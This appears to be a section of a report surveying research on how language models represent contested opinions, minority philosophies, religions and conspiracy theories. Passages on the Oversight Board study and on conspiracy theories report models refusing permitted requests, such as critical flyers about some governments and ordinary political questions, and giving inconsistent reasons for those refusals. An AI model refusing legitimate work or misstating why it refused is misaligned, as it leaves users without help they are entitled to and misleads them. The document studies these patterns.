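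If a model always answers "good" in the survey on having children, 30 percentage points of its probability would have to move one step and 10 points two steps to match the survey. This makes W equal to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. With three options, N − 1 is 2, so the model scores 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75.

OpenAI's tuned models matched the public less well than its base models, which had no post-training. For example, the base model davinci scored 0.792 for its match with political moderates, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. AI21 Labs' tuned model scored about the same as its base models. All 60 demographic groups in the surveys were closer to the public as a whole than any of the nine models was.

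The score has a weakness that favors base models. In the example, a model that gives each answer a one-third chance also scores exactly 0.75, so the score can't distinguish a model that always repeats the majority view from one that picks at random. OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, scored 0.822 for moderates, well above the much larger davinci. Ada is unlikely to have understood American opinion better, and may have scored higher because its probabilities were spread more evenly across the answers.

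The spread of a model's answers is better evidence of narrowing. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that these answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within either group. For example, the model gave Joe Biden a 99 percent approval rating, which is higher than any group of Democrats would give him.

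OpenAI's tuned models also moved towards the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including Mormons, widowed people and people over 65. OpenAI had reported that almost none of the raters for InstructGPT, an early tuned model, were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the raters caused the pattern, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models. They also leave open whether multiple-choice results apply to ordinary conversation, where a model can describe several views.

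### Variety in newer models

Researchers still find less variety of opinion in newer models than among people, though they measure it in different ways. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) reports that models made different groups' opinions too similar, predicting too much concern about climate change among the less concerned groups and too little among the more concerned. They also predicted the same difference between men and women in every group, which was right for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans.

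In November 2026, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen gave two psychological questionnaires about the nature of the world to eight models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash (*Worldviews in Large Language Models*). The first has 18 items and measures how much someone sees the world as good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (animate and intentional rather than mechanical). The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 5,171 adults.

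On average, the models scored below the human mean on all four scales, and they differed from each other less than people do. The gap from the human mean was largest for "alive". Claude Opus 5, however, scored close to the human mean on the other three scales.

To find out where the gap came from, the researchers also tested Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, before and after post-training. The pretrained version scored within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained version scored about the same on "enticing" but fell significantly on the other three, to below the human range. Both versions had the same pretraining, so something in Meta's post-training must have changed the answers.

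Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to expect harm in users' requests could lead it to describe the world as more dangerous. This is a plausible explanation for the results on "safe" but a less obvious one for "alive". Meta's post-training combined example answers, a reward model and direct training on preferences, and comparing one pair of models can't show which of these mattered. The human sample was also self-selected and mostly American, so people from cultures that regard rivers and mountains as living beings might differ even more from the models.

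The second questionnaire offered 119 positions on subjects such as human nature, knowledge and morality. The eight models agreed on about half of them. For instance, they all described the social and political order as unjust and people as interdependent. They disagreed most about whether morality has a transcendent source, whether tradition is a source of knowledge and whether the group comes before the individual. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B, both Chinese, endorsed collectivism. There are no human results for this questionnaire, so it's unclear whether people would agree with each other more or less than the models did.

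A short instruction could change many of these answers. Telling the models "You are a philosopher", for example, moved them towards the view that reality is spiritual. The default answer is therefore only one of several a model can produce, and it is weak evidence of how well the model would explain collectivism or animism if asked.

### Groups and the dissenters inside them

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the worry about narrowing. Brown and colleagues had three models label comments and emails as toxic, offensive or polite, using three versions of the instructions. Researchers had already collected labels for the same texts from people whose gender, education and, in most cases, race they knew. Brown and colleagues used 75,223 model labels to check whose labels the models matched.

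The study found no large, systematic tilt for or against any demographic group. The estimated probability that a model agreed with a member of a given group ranged from 0.46 to 0.55, and the direction of the differences varied. The models agreed more with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White annotators in one of the two sets of toxicity labels. How much annotators disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than their demographics did.

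This result can occur even when a model severely narrows the range of views it expresses. If men and women both split 60, 30 and 10 percent among three answers, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with 60 percent of each group. It shows no gender bias, but it never gives the answers preferred by the other 40 percent of each group. An audit by demographic group can't detect that loss when people with a minority viewpoint are spread across the groups, as vegans and antinatalists largely are.

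Brown and colleagues also reduced each trait to two categories, such as White and non-White, and did not study religion or philosophy. Their results are reassuring about using models to label text by the standards of large groups, but they don't show whether a model would label a sermon from a small religion as that religion's members would.

### A lean towards existing policy

A model's answers can also favor whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović, of the University of Waterloo, tested this with policy dilemmas that they described either as a new proposal or as an existing rule. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives an example in which a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause,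 but when the staffer asked whether to repeal an existing pause, it advised keeping the rule.

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios about animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent and gave each version to six chatbots, which produced 28,800 answers. On average, the chatbots backed a policy about 70 percent of the time when it already existed and about 34 percent when it was new. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

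The researchers also report that the odds of a favorable answer were 7.5 times higher for an existing policy. The two averages alone imply a ratio of about 4.5 (70/30 divided by 34/66), so the larger figure probably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between scenarios. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 percent of the variation, so the tendency is shared across them. The study did not compare models before and after post-training, so it can't show that post-training caused the tendency.

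People have a similar bias, and caution about change is often sensible. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports on a separate study in which models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when action might help more people. The models also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing the question could reverse their advice.

Because of this bias, a chatbot would give more support to a movement to ban fur farming if the user said that the ban was already law, although the arguments about animals would be identical. Most minority movements want to change something, so the bias probably works against them on average. In the Waterloo tests, however, chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of it, and 40 percent of the recipes were vegetarian or vegan.

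### What the companies' rules require

Developers' written rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, also set out how models should treat disagreement. OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and the company's proposed rules. The company concedes that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

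The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells the model to have no agenda of its own and to take an objective point of view by default. On a disputed question, the model should explain the strongest case for each significant position in terms its supporters would use. It should also give each position attention in proportion to the evidence for it, to avoid false balance. If a user asks for the case for just one side, the model should normally provide it.

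The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on all sides of deep moral and political divides. Claude should use neutral terms, offer balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked, it may decline to share its opinion while acknowledging that it has one. It should also be able to argue for a position it doesn't hold in terms that the position's supporters would accept. This reticence applies mainly to questions, such as the ethics of abortion, on which reasonable, informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly.

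The two documents mostly agree, and both should help someone who asks a direct question about an obscure view. A model that followed either would explain Benatar's asymmetry in terms that Benatar would recognize. Neither requires the model to mention antinatalism to a couple who ask whether to have a second child. Someone must decide which positions are "significant" or which disagreements are "reasonable", and a view that few people have heard of could fail either test without anyone examining its arguments.

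Proportion to evidence is also an awkward standard for moral claims such as Benatar's asymmetry, which no measurement can settle. A model that tried to apply it might judge the claim by its popularity instead.

OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal, alongside helping users and preventing serious harm. Such a goal can give a developer a reason to prefer a bland answer about a hated movement to an accurate one.

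### How the companies test their rules

In October 2025, OpenAI described a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic range from neutral to heavily slanted to the left or right. An LLM judge checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias. But most of those answers concern things like code and cooking, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted.

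Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness with matched pairs of requests on 150 topics. In the November 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated both sides alike in 97 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 percent and GPT-5 in 89 percent. Another Claude model judged the responses.

The two tests would detect different faults. A model that always took the user's side could do well on Anthropic's matched pairs, because it would help each side equally, but it would lose points on OpenAI's test for amplifying the user's view. Both tests focus on politics, and Anthropic's pairs mostly set the American left against the American right. A position outside that divide, such as anarchism or antinatalism, has no obvious opposing view to pair it with.

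OpenAI has a broader test of whether its models follow the Model Spec, with 596 prompts that cover 225 points in the document (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking scores each answer from 1 to 7 using the rules and a short guide to the prompt, and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 percent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. The test averages fewer than three prompts per point, so these results can't show how a model handles contested questions in particular. Guo and Wolfe call the test a low-resolution view and warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

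*SpecEval* (2025), a similar check run by outsiders, tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Language models again did the grading. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions but worse at avoiding political manipulation.

### Government rules

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The models must be truthful about facts and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favor ideological dogmas. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma. It covers only models the government buys, but a company may find it simpler to train one model for both the government and the public.

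The order's only example comes from one side of American politics, which makes its idea of neutrality look partisan. But the order lets companies meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as their instructions to the model, their written rules and their test results. That is a much milder requirement than having the government test whether answers are neutral.

A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the FTC's premise speculative.

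China directly regulates what models say. Its measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard directs developers to test their models on two sets of questions. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and history. To comply, a model therefore has to discuss the political system acceptably rather than refuse all political questions.

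### Reluctance to criticize restrictive governments

Censorship may also influence models that censors don't control. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies, five of them American. It asked about five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports that the models refused 34 percent of requests for critical flyers and satirical limericks about the first group and 14 percent of those about the second.

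ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Some models claimed to have a general policy against criticizing named leaders, then criticized other leaders by name. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia.

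The board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused. It couldn't identify the cause, which might be the training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. One innocent possibility is concern for the user, who could go to prison for handing out the flyer. The user began the request by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model might reasonably have assumed that the user was there, wherever the computer was. That explanation fits the limericks less well, because the user didn't mention a protest when asking for them.

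The pattern was also narrower than the headline figure suggests. When the board asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a government was doing well, or whether it deserved support or protest, the refusal rates for the two groups did not differ significantly. When the models did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because of the danger to the protester.

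The test covered seven prompts in English. The board turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so the results show how the underlying models behaved, not what a user of the ChatGPT or Claude app would have seen. Even so, an exiled dissident may get less help with a leaflet than a critic of a democratic government would, and the exile's view probably has fewer outlets already.

Training text can produce a similar effect without any rule. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in an open training corpus contained text that overlapped heavily with Chinese state-coordinated news. That was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

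The researchers then gave Llama 2, an older open model, additional pretraining on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. Each retrained model had also gone through ordinary post-training in English, which did not remove the influence.

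Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a language. Commercial models described a government more favorably in its country's own language where the state controlled the media more tightly. This is only a correlation, but together with the Llama experiment it suggests that the training text could plausibly explain part of what the Oversight Board saw. It can't explain all of it, since the board asked its questions in English.

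### Political figures and the possibility of neutrality

Models can express opinions that users didn't ask for. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positively the writer probably viewed the person. They tested each model in up to six languages.

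The ratings depended on the model's country of origin and the language it answered in. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models also varied within each country. Google's Gemini was more favorable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality and environmental protection, and the models from OpenAI and Anthropic were closer to Grok than to Gemini. All of these models are now out of date.

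The method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is, but each model judged the tone of its own description, so two models could write the same text and rate it differently. Using a single judge for all 19 models would have separated differences in description from differences in judgment. The title also suggests a cause that Buyl and colleagues did not test. They acknowledge that they lacked the information to identify why the models differ. A Chinese model might resemble official Chinese opinion because of its creators, government rules or its training text.

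Buyl and colleagues doubt that anyone could make a model neutral. They draw on the philosophers Michel Foucault, Antonio Gramsci and Chantal Mouffe to argue that people define "neutral" from within a culture and an ideology. Calling Snowden a "whistleblower" takes one side, calling him a "leaker" arguably takes the other, and even using both words assumes that both deserve a hearing. They therefore fear that governments could use neutrality rules to restrict speech. They would prefer transparency rules and a market with many models that differ openly.

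One reply is that a standard can be useful even if nobody can meet it perfectly. Every judge has opinions, but a judge who lets one side speak for an hour and the other for five minutes is clearly unfair. Anthropic's paired requests test for that kind of unfairness without requiring anyone to define a neutral answer. Buyl and colleagues could answer that somebody still chose the pairs. That is true, and a good reason to publish them, but a model that mocks one side is still less fair than one that mocks neither.

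A model can respond to a contested question by stating the established facts and attributing judgments to the people who make them. For example, it can say that Edward Snowden gave classified documents to journalists, which is not disputed, and report who thinks he deserves admiration and who does not. The model still has to choose which facts to include, so this approach reduces the need for contested judgments but does not remove it.

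The case for many different models also depends on how people use them. Variety helps readers who compare several models, but someone who always asks the same one gets only the views it selects. Even comparing models may not help with a small religion or an unpopular philosophy, because leading models with Western, Chinese and Russian outlooks could all describe it equally badly.

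## Explaining a philosophy or movement on request

OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules ask their models to explain positions in terms that supporters would accept. Researchers and a religious organization have tested how models answer direct questions about a theory, a dispute or a belief.

### Rawls and Nozick in a world of shapes

A model can recite a famous theory without being able to work out what it implies. *Triangles, Justice, and AI* (Asghari and Biały, 2025) tested both abilities by asking seven models about the rival theories of justice of the American philosophers John Rawls and Robert Nozick.

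Rawls asks what rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows whether they will be rich or poor, healthy or ill. He argues that they would first choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would allow inequalities only if everyone had a fair chance of reaching the better positions and the inequalities brought the greatest benefit to the people who are worst off. The second condition is called the difference principle.

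Nozick starts from individual rights. He holds that people are entitled to what they own if they acquired it justly, or received it through a voluntary exchange or gift from someone who owned it justly. He thinks that past injustices should be corrected, but not inequality alone, and that the state should do little more than protect life, liberty and property.

The models had to apply one theory or the other to a world of sentient two-dimensional shapes. Shapes with fewer angles can join the Highest Council more easily, and no shape chooses its number of angles. Asghari and Biały found no earlier use of this example online, so the models probably couldn't copy an answer. The two researchers graded each answer for correct recall of the theory, application to the shapes and reflection on its own reasoning. The table shows the grades for recall and application.

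| Model | Rawls recalled | Rawls applied | Nozick recalled | Nozick applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma 2 27B | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| QwQ 32B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Only QwQ, an experimental Alibaba model trained to reason at length, earned credit for reflection, which the prompt had not requested. Its answer on Rawls compared a shape's number of angles to a natural talent and first proposed compensating the shapes with many angles. It then reconsidered, because Rawls allows an advantage that helps those who lack it. Triangles might keep their easier access to the Council if they used it to improve the lives of pentagons and hexagons. Its answer on Nozick noted that his theory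 is mainly about property and transactions, so it doesn't neatly fit a question about political office.

The generic answers contained proposals that almost anyone who favors equality or liberty might make. Qwen2.5 suggested rules of interaction that would let all shapes form relationships without prejudice, which has little to do with Rawls. Llama 3.3 based part of its answer about Nozick on non-discrimination, which is not one of his concepts. To explain a theory well, a model has to use the ideas that distinguish that theory from similar ones.

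In QwQ's answer on Rawls, the suggestion about the triangles meets the difference principle but seems to violate Rawls's other condition, since a square and a hexagon would not have a fair chance of the same office. Asghari and Biały call this answer slightly weaker than the one on Nozick but still give it full marks.

Two models confused Nozick with his more famous rival, Rawls. Qwen2.5 called Nozick's theory "justice as fairness", which is Rawls's name for his own theory, and credited Nozick with Rawls's difference principle. Llama 3.1 credited Nozick with the maximin principle, the idea of making the worst off as well off as possible, which philosophers associate with Rawls. These are two answers from the two smallest models in the test, so they don't show how common this mistake is.

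The same two models misread the question about Rawls, treating shapes with fewer angles as worse off. In Edwin Abbott's novel *Flatland* (1884), which is also about living shapes, those with more sides rank higher. The models may have followed that familiar ranking rather than the prompt.

Asghari and Biały graded the answers against their own understanding of the theories, and some grades are generous. They credit Llama 3.1 with applying Rawls, although its answer offered priority access to the shapes already favored. They acknowledge that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points, which may have helped QwQ and hurt Claude. All seven models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

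Rawls and Nozick are also very well known. Asghari and Biały tested four of the models for perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Famous passages by Rawls scored between 2 and 4, and those by Nozick between 3 and 14, while a random remark by a colleague scored at least 140. The models had clearly learned from text by or about both men, so their success with these two philosophers is weak evidence of how well they explain obscure views.

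All seven models recalled Rawls fully, but only four recalled Nozick fully. Asghari and Biały think this is probably because other writers cite Rawls more. The question may also have suited Rawls better, since his theory deals directly with unchosen traits and access to office.

### Stating a view or reporting a disagreement

Someone who asks whether the mind is physical may want the model's own answer or want to know what philosophers think. A forum post from January 2025, *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, tested the first kind of request by giving DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2 40 questions from a large survey of philosophers. The prompt asked how each model would answer "if you had opinions on them".

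All five models chose physicalism (the mind is physical), moral realism (there are objective moral truths) and compatibilism (free will can exist even if earlier causes determine everything). They gave similar answers on more than half of the questions but differed on some others. On eating animals, for example, two chose veganism, Claude chose vegetarianism, and Gemini and Grok accepted eating meat.

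A student who read only these answers might conclude that philosophers have settled the debate about the mind. The prompt asked for opinions, so the models were not wrong to give them. But the question "How do philosophers divide over whether the mind is physical?" calls for an answer that names the main positions, gives a rough idea of each one's support and explains why people hold them. A researcher could check such an answer against the survey's results, though these apply only to philosophers who publish in English.

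Naming a position is also weak evidence that a model understands it. DeepSeek-R1 chose deontology, the view that moral rules and duties limit what we may do even for good ends. But when asked about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, it approved and called its reason consequentialist, or based on outcomes. Many deontologists would also divert the trolley, but for a different reason. Claude gave a reason they could accept, which is that diverting the trolley doesn't use anyone merely as a means.

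Models seem better at reporting a group's disagreements than at reproducing them. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) tested three open models on the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. In one condition, each model estimated the percentage of a country's people who would choose each option. In the other, it answered as a typical person from that country, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each option. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the real survey, the stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 and the probabilities 0.77 to 0.80.

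On 37 percent of questions, the answer the model estimated to be most popular in a group differed from the one it was most likely to choose when answering as a member of that group. A user who wants to know what a group thinks should therefore ask the model what percentage of its members hold each view, rather than telling it to answer as one of them.

A good match doesn't prove that a model knows much about the group. When the researchers asked the OLMo 3.1 model for percentages without naming any country, Mongolia was the second-closest match among 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were spread almost evenly across the options, so any fairly even set of percentages would have fit them. The same could happen with a small philosophical school whose members disagree widely.

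Studies of simulated philosophers find the same loss of disagreement. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) had GPT-3.5 imitate 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science who had rated 30 statements, on a scale from 0 to 100, about whether science describes reality. The average ratings of the real and imitated groups differed by 8 or 9 points per statement. But the real people's ratings were more spread out, with standard deviations 12 to 15 points larger. When rating the claim that the main goal of physics is to give us true theories, real physicists used the whole scale, while the imitated physicists gave similar ratings.

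Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, found a similar collapse when seven models simulated 277 professional philosophers, partly because the models treated specialists in a field as if they held very similar views. That assumption could also distort a description, for example if a model wrote that "ethicists believe" something on which ethicists are divided.

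The problem persists in newer models. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which tested models including GPT-6.1 Sol, reports that simulated American voters vary less within each party than real ones. These tests measure imitation, so a model that fails them might still describe the same disagreement correctly when asked.

### Expert grades in 15 countries

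Many disputed subjects have no equivalent of the philosophers' survey, so researchers have to rely on experts. In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on two sensitive topics in each of 15 countries. The topics included caste in India, secularism in France and West Papua in Indonesia. For each topic, one expert wrote or checked a short reference paragraph. Other experts then asked the chatbots for brief descriptions, in English and local languages, and graded the answers from 1 to 5.

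The experts graded the chatbots on factuality, neutrality (avoiding partisan language), balance (treating the relevant sides fairly) and tone (suitability for professional use). Average neutrality scores ranged from about 3.75 to 4.69 by country, and tone scores from 4.00 to 4.56. Balance scores were lower, from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil. The chatbots usually sounded impartial but did less well at treating the relevant sides fairly.

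In the French results, the chatbots described *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism, in measured terms and mentioned disputes over headscarves. But they often left out the laws at the center of those disputes, including the 2004 ban on conspicuous religious symbols in schools and the 2010 ban on covering the face. When asked about political extremism, several focused more on the far right than on the far left, Islamist networks and excessive use of state power. A reader could find such an answer inoffensive and still not learn what the two sides disagree about.

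Dragomir and colleagues found that chatbots were similarly vague about West Papua, referring to "long-standing tensions" without conveying the full extent of the allegations against the security forces. By contrast, several chatbots described the persecution of LGBTQ+ people in Egypt in detail, including police entrapment and forced medical examinations. The researchers attribute the difference to decades of human rights reporting on Egypt. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why France, which writers have documented extensively, received one of the lowest grades for balance.

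Each topic's overall grade is the average of the four scores, so high marks for neutrality and tone can hide a serious omission. An answer with 5 for neutrality, 5 for tone, 4 for factuality and only 2 for balance would still get a 4 overall. Of the chatbots with reported overall averages, Grok scored highest at 4.59 and Meta AI lowest at 3.63. These averages don't show which chatbot best describes minority positions.

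Comparisons between countries are also uncertain, because the topics differed. The British experts graded answers about the National Health Service and immigration, while the Peruvian topics included the memory of an internal armed conflict. A health service may be easier to summarize fairly than a war. The questions were also about issues rather than the beliefs of particular groups, so the study didn't test whether a supporter of West Papuan independence would recognize their own views in the chatbots' account of that position.

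### A religious movement grades the models

The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organization, graded AI models by its own doctrine in its *AI Christian Benchmark*. Seven Christian scholars scored seven AI platforms' answers to common Google searches such as "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" An answer scored 65 or more if it broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a statement of belief that most Christian churches share, and 80 or more if it also reflected the Coalition's founding documents and historic Protestant creeds.

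DeepSeek R1 and Perplexity had the highest average scores, at 64, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (61), GPT-4o (59), Grok 4 (52), Claude 4 Sonnet (50) and a Llama model (40), according to the executive summary by Graham (2025). The scholars marked down answers that gave similar space to several religions. For instance, when asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o described Christian, Islamic, historical, Jewish and non-religious views. A Muslim user might consider that a better answer than a purely Christian one.

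These scores mostly measure what a model writes when nobody has specified a religion. The Gospel Coalition reports that every platform could score 100 when prompted for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed and a named tradition, so the models could evidently state the doctrine. "What is the gospel?", the question that is most clearly a request for a Christian teaching, had the highest average score at 66, and no other question averaged above 57. "Does God exist?" calls for a judgment, and many people who ask it are not Christians.

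The benchmark can show developers what one group of believers finds inaccurate or dismissive, and some of the group's objections are valid whether or not one shares its faith. For example, Llama created a false balance when it described the existence of Jesus as a matter of ongoing debate among historians. Historians generally agree that he was a real person, as GPT-4o correctly stated.

The benchmark tested only Christianity, so it can't show whether a model treats religions equally. It also can't show whether other Christians would agree with the grades. An accurate account of Catholic teaching could score below 80 because it departs from Protestant creeds. The graders' convictions are built into the standard, whereas the Brazilian economists who rated ChatGPT were influenced by theirs without being asked to apply them.

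The boundaries between the report's categories are also unclear. In 2025, the report placed Claude among three platforms that guided readers away from Christianity, but described its answers as a less thorough version of the "all sides" approach. The G20 Interfaith Forum presentation *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) counts two platforms that nudge users away and three that give pluralist answers, while the earlier report counted three and two, respectively.

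The Gospel Coalition attributes the gaps between platforms to differences in post-training and says no other theory can explain them. Other differences might also explain them, since Perplexity searches the web and Llama's answers were only a third as long as the others', which left less room for doctrine. Nobody tested the same model before and after post-training.

A second Christian benchmark has a similar limitation. Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches, scores models on human flourishing in general and again from a Christian perspective. In Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), all five models tested in both December and June scored 14 to 18 points lower in June on the Christian test than on the general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 79 on the general test and 61 on the Christian one. Sound secular advice may lose points on the Christian test even if it doesn't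 misrepresent Christianity.

The Gospel Coalition recommends that models answer a religious question from the perspective of the tradition it concerns, then offer other perspectives. That would work well for "What is the gospel?" but less well for "Who is Jesus?", which concerns at least two religions. Someone who asks whether God exists would get an answer that assumes he does.

### Conspiracy theories

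A model that describes a false position sympathetically could spread it. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat systems in late 2024 on nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, including the claims that the US government was behind the attacks of September 11, 2001 and that Barack Obama was born in Kenya. The other four were about recent events and included the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton.

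The researchers wrote 5 to 15 questions about each theory, in the voice of someone casually curious. Some were neutral ("What are chemtrails?") and some assumed the theory was true ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?"). They then coded the answers for ten features, including whether an answer described the theory, countered it with facts or presented it as equal to the established account.

Most answers described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Questions that assumed the theory was true drew factual corrections 78 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for neutral questions. Perplexity corrected claims and pointed users to reliable sources most consistently. Gemini 1.5 Flash declined to help with 36 questions, often political ones, and gave a stock reply instead. These refusals don't spread false claims, but they leave a worried relative without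 an explanation of what a family member has started to believe.

At the other extreme, Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" responded to a question about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election with a joke that smoke might mean a fire or just burnt toast, and ended with the claim that the truth "remains elusive". It also directed users who asked about September 11 to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. FitzGerald and colleagues count such referrals as harmful. A historian studying the movement would want the links, but a casual user would also need to be told that the sites promote a conspiracy theory.

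The systems gave their most even-handed answers about the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. All were largely non-committal, and they often set theories about the CIA or the Mafia beside the official finding that Lee Harvey Oswald was the killer. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that this is because many questions about the case remain open, but they consider it a weakness in the systems' safeguards. They argue that belief in one conspiracy theory makes people more likely to believe others.

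The researchers also infer that companies concentrate their safeguards on racist theories, partly because those theories drew the most explicit disapproval. That evidence is weak because the coders agreed less about disapproval than about any other feature. All seven systems are also obsolete.

The larger limitation is that the study measured how firmly the systems pushed back, not how accurately they described what believers think. One typical answer said there was no evidence that anyone had engineered Hurricane Milton and that the idea had circulated on social media. This is correct, but it doesn't explain who is supposed to have done it, how, or why anyone found the story convincing. A useful explanation would answer those questions and also reject the claim.

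### How attribution works and where it fails

Attribution lets a reader check a description of Benatar's asymmetry without deciding whether he is right. It also works for false claims. For example, a model can truthfully state that some people claimed online that Democrats created Hurricane Milton, without endorsing that false theory.

An answer about a factual claim should describe the evidence as well as identify who holds it to be true, because attribution alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. One ChatGPT answer about Kennedy included the statement that each theory "has its proponents and critics", which is true of almost any theory, including the theory that the Earth is flat. An answer about a moral claim should give the main arguments and objections.

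The order of the sentences can also matter. FitzGerald and colleagues criticize an answer that mentioned the idea of CIA involvement in its first sentence, before naming Oswald, although it later acknowledged there was no concrete evidence. They worry that this order encourages doubt about the official account. But if the user had asked about the CIA, it would be natural to start there, and describing the evidence clearly in the same sentence would address most of the concern.

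Vague attribution can give a claim unearned authority. DeepSeek's answer on the resurrection, which The Gospel Coalition singled out for praise, was that believers consider it a fact and "many scholars" consider it highly probable. The answer doesn't specify whether these scholars are mostly Christian theologians or historians of all faiths and none, and a reader would judge the claim very differently depending on which they are.

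Too much attribution can make an accepted fact sound like a matter of opinion. "Christians believe that Jesus existed" is true, but it suggests that his existence is an article of faith, when historians generally accept it. Verb choice can also slant an answer. Writing that Benatar "claims" something and that his critics "point out" a problem with it implies that the critics are right.

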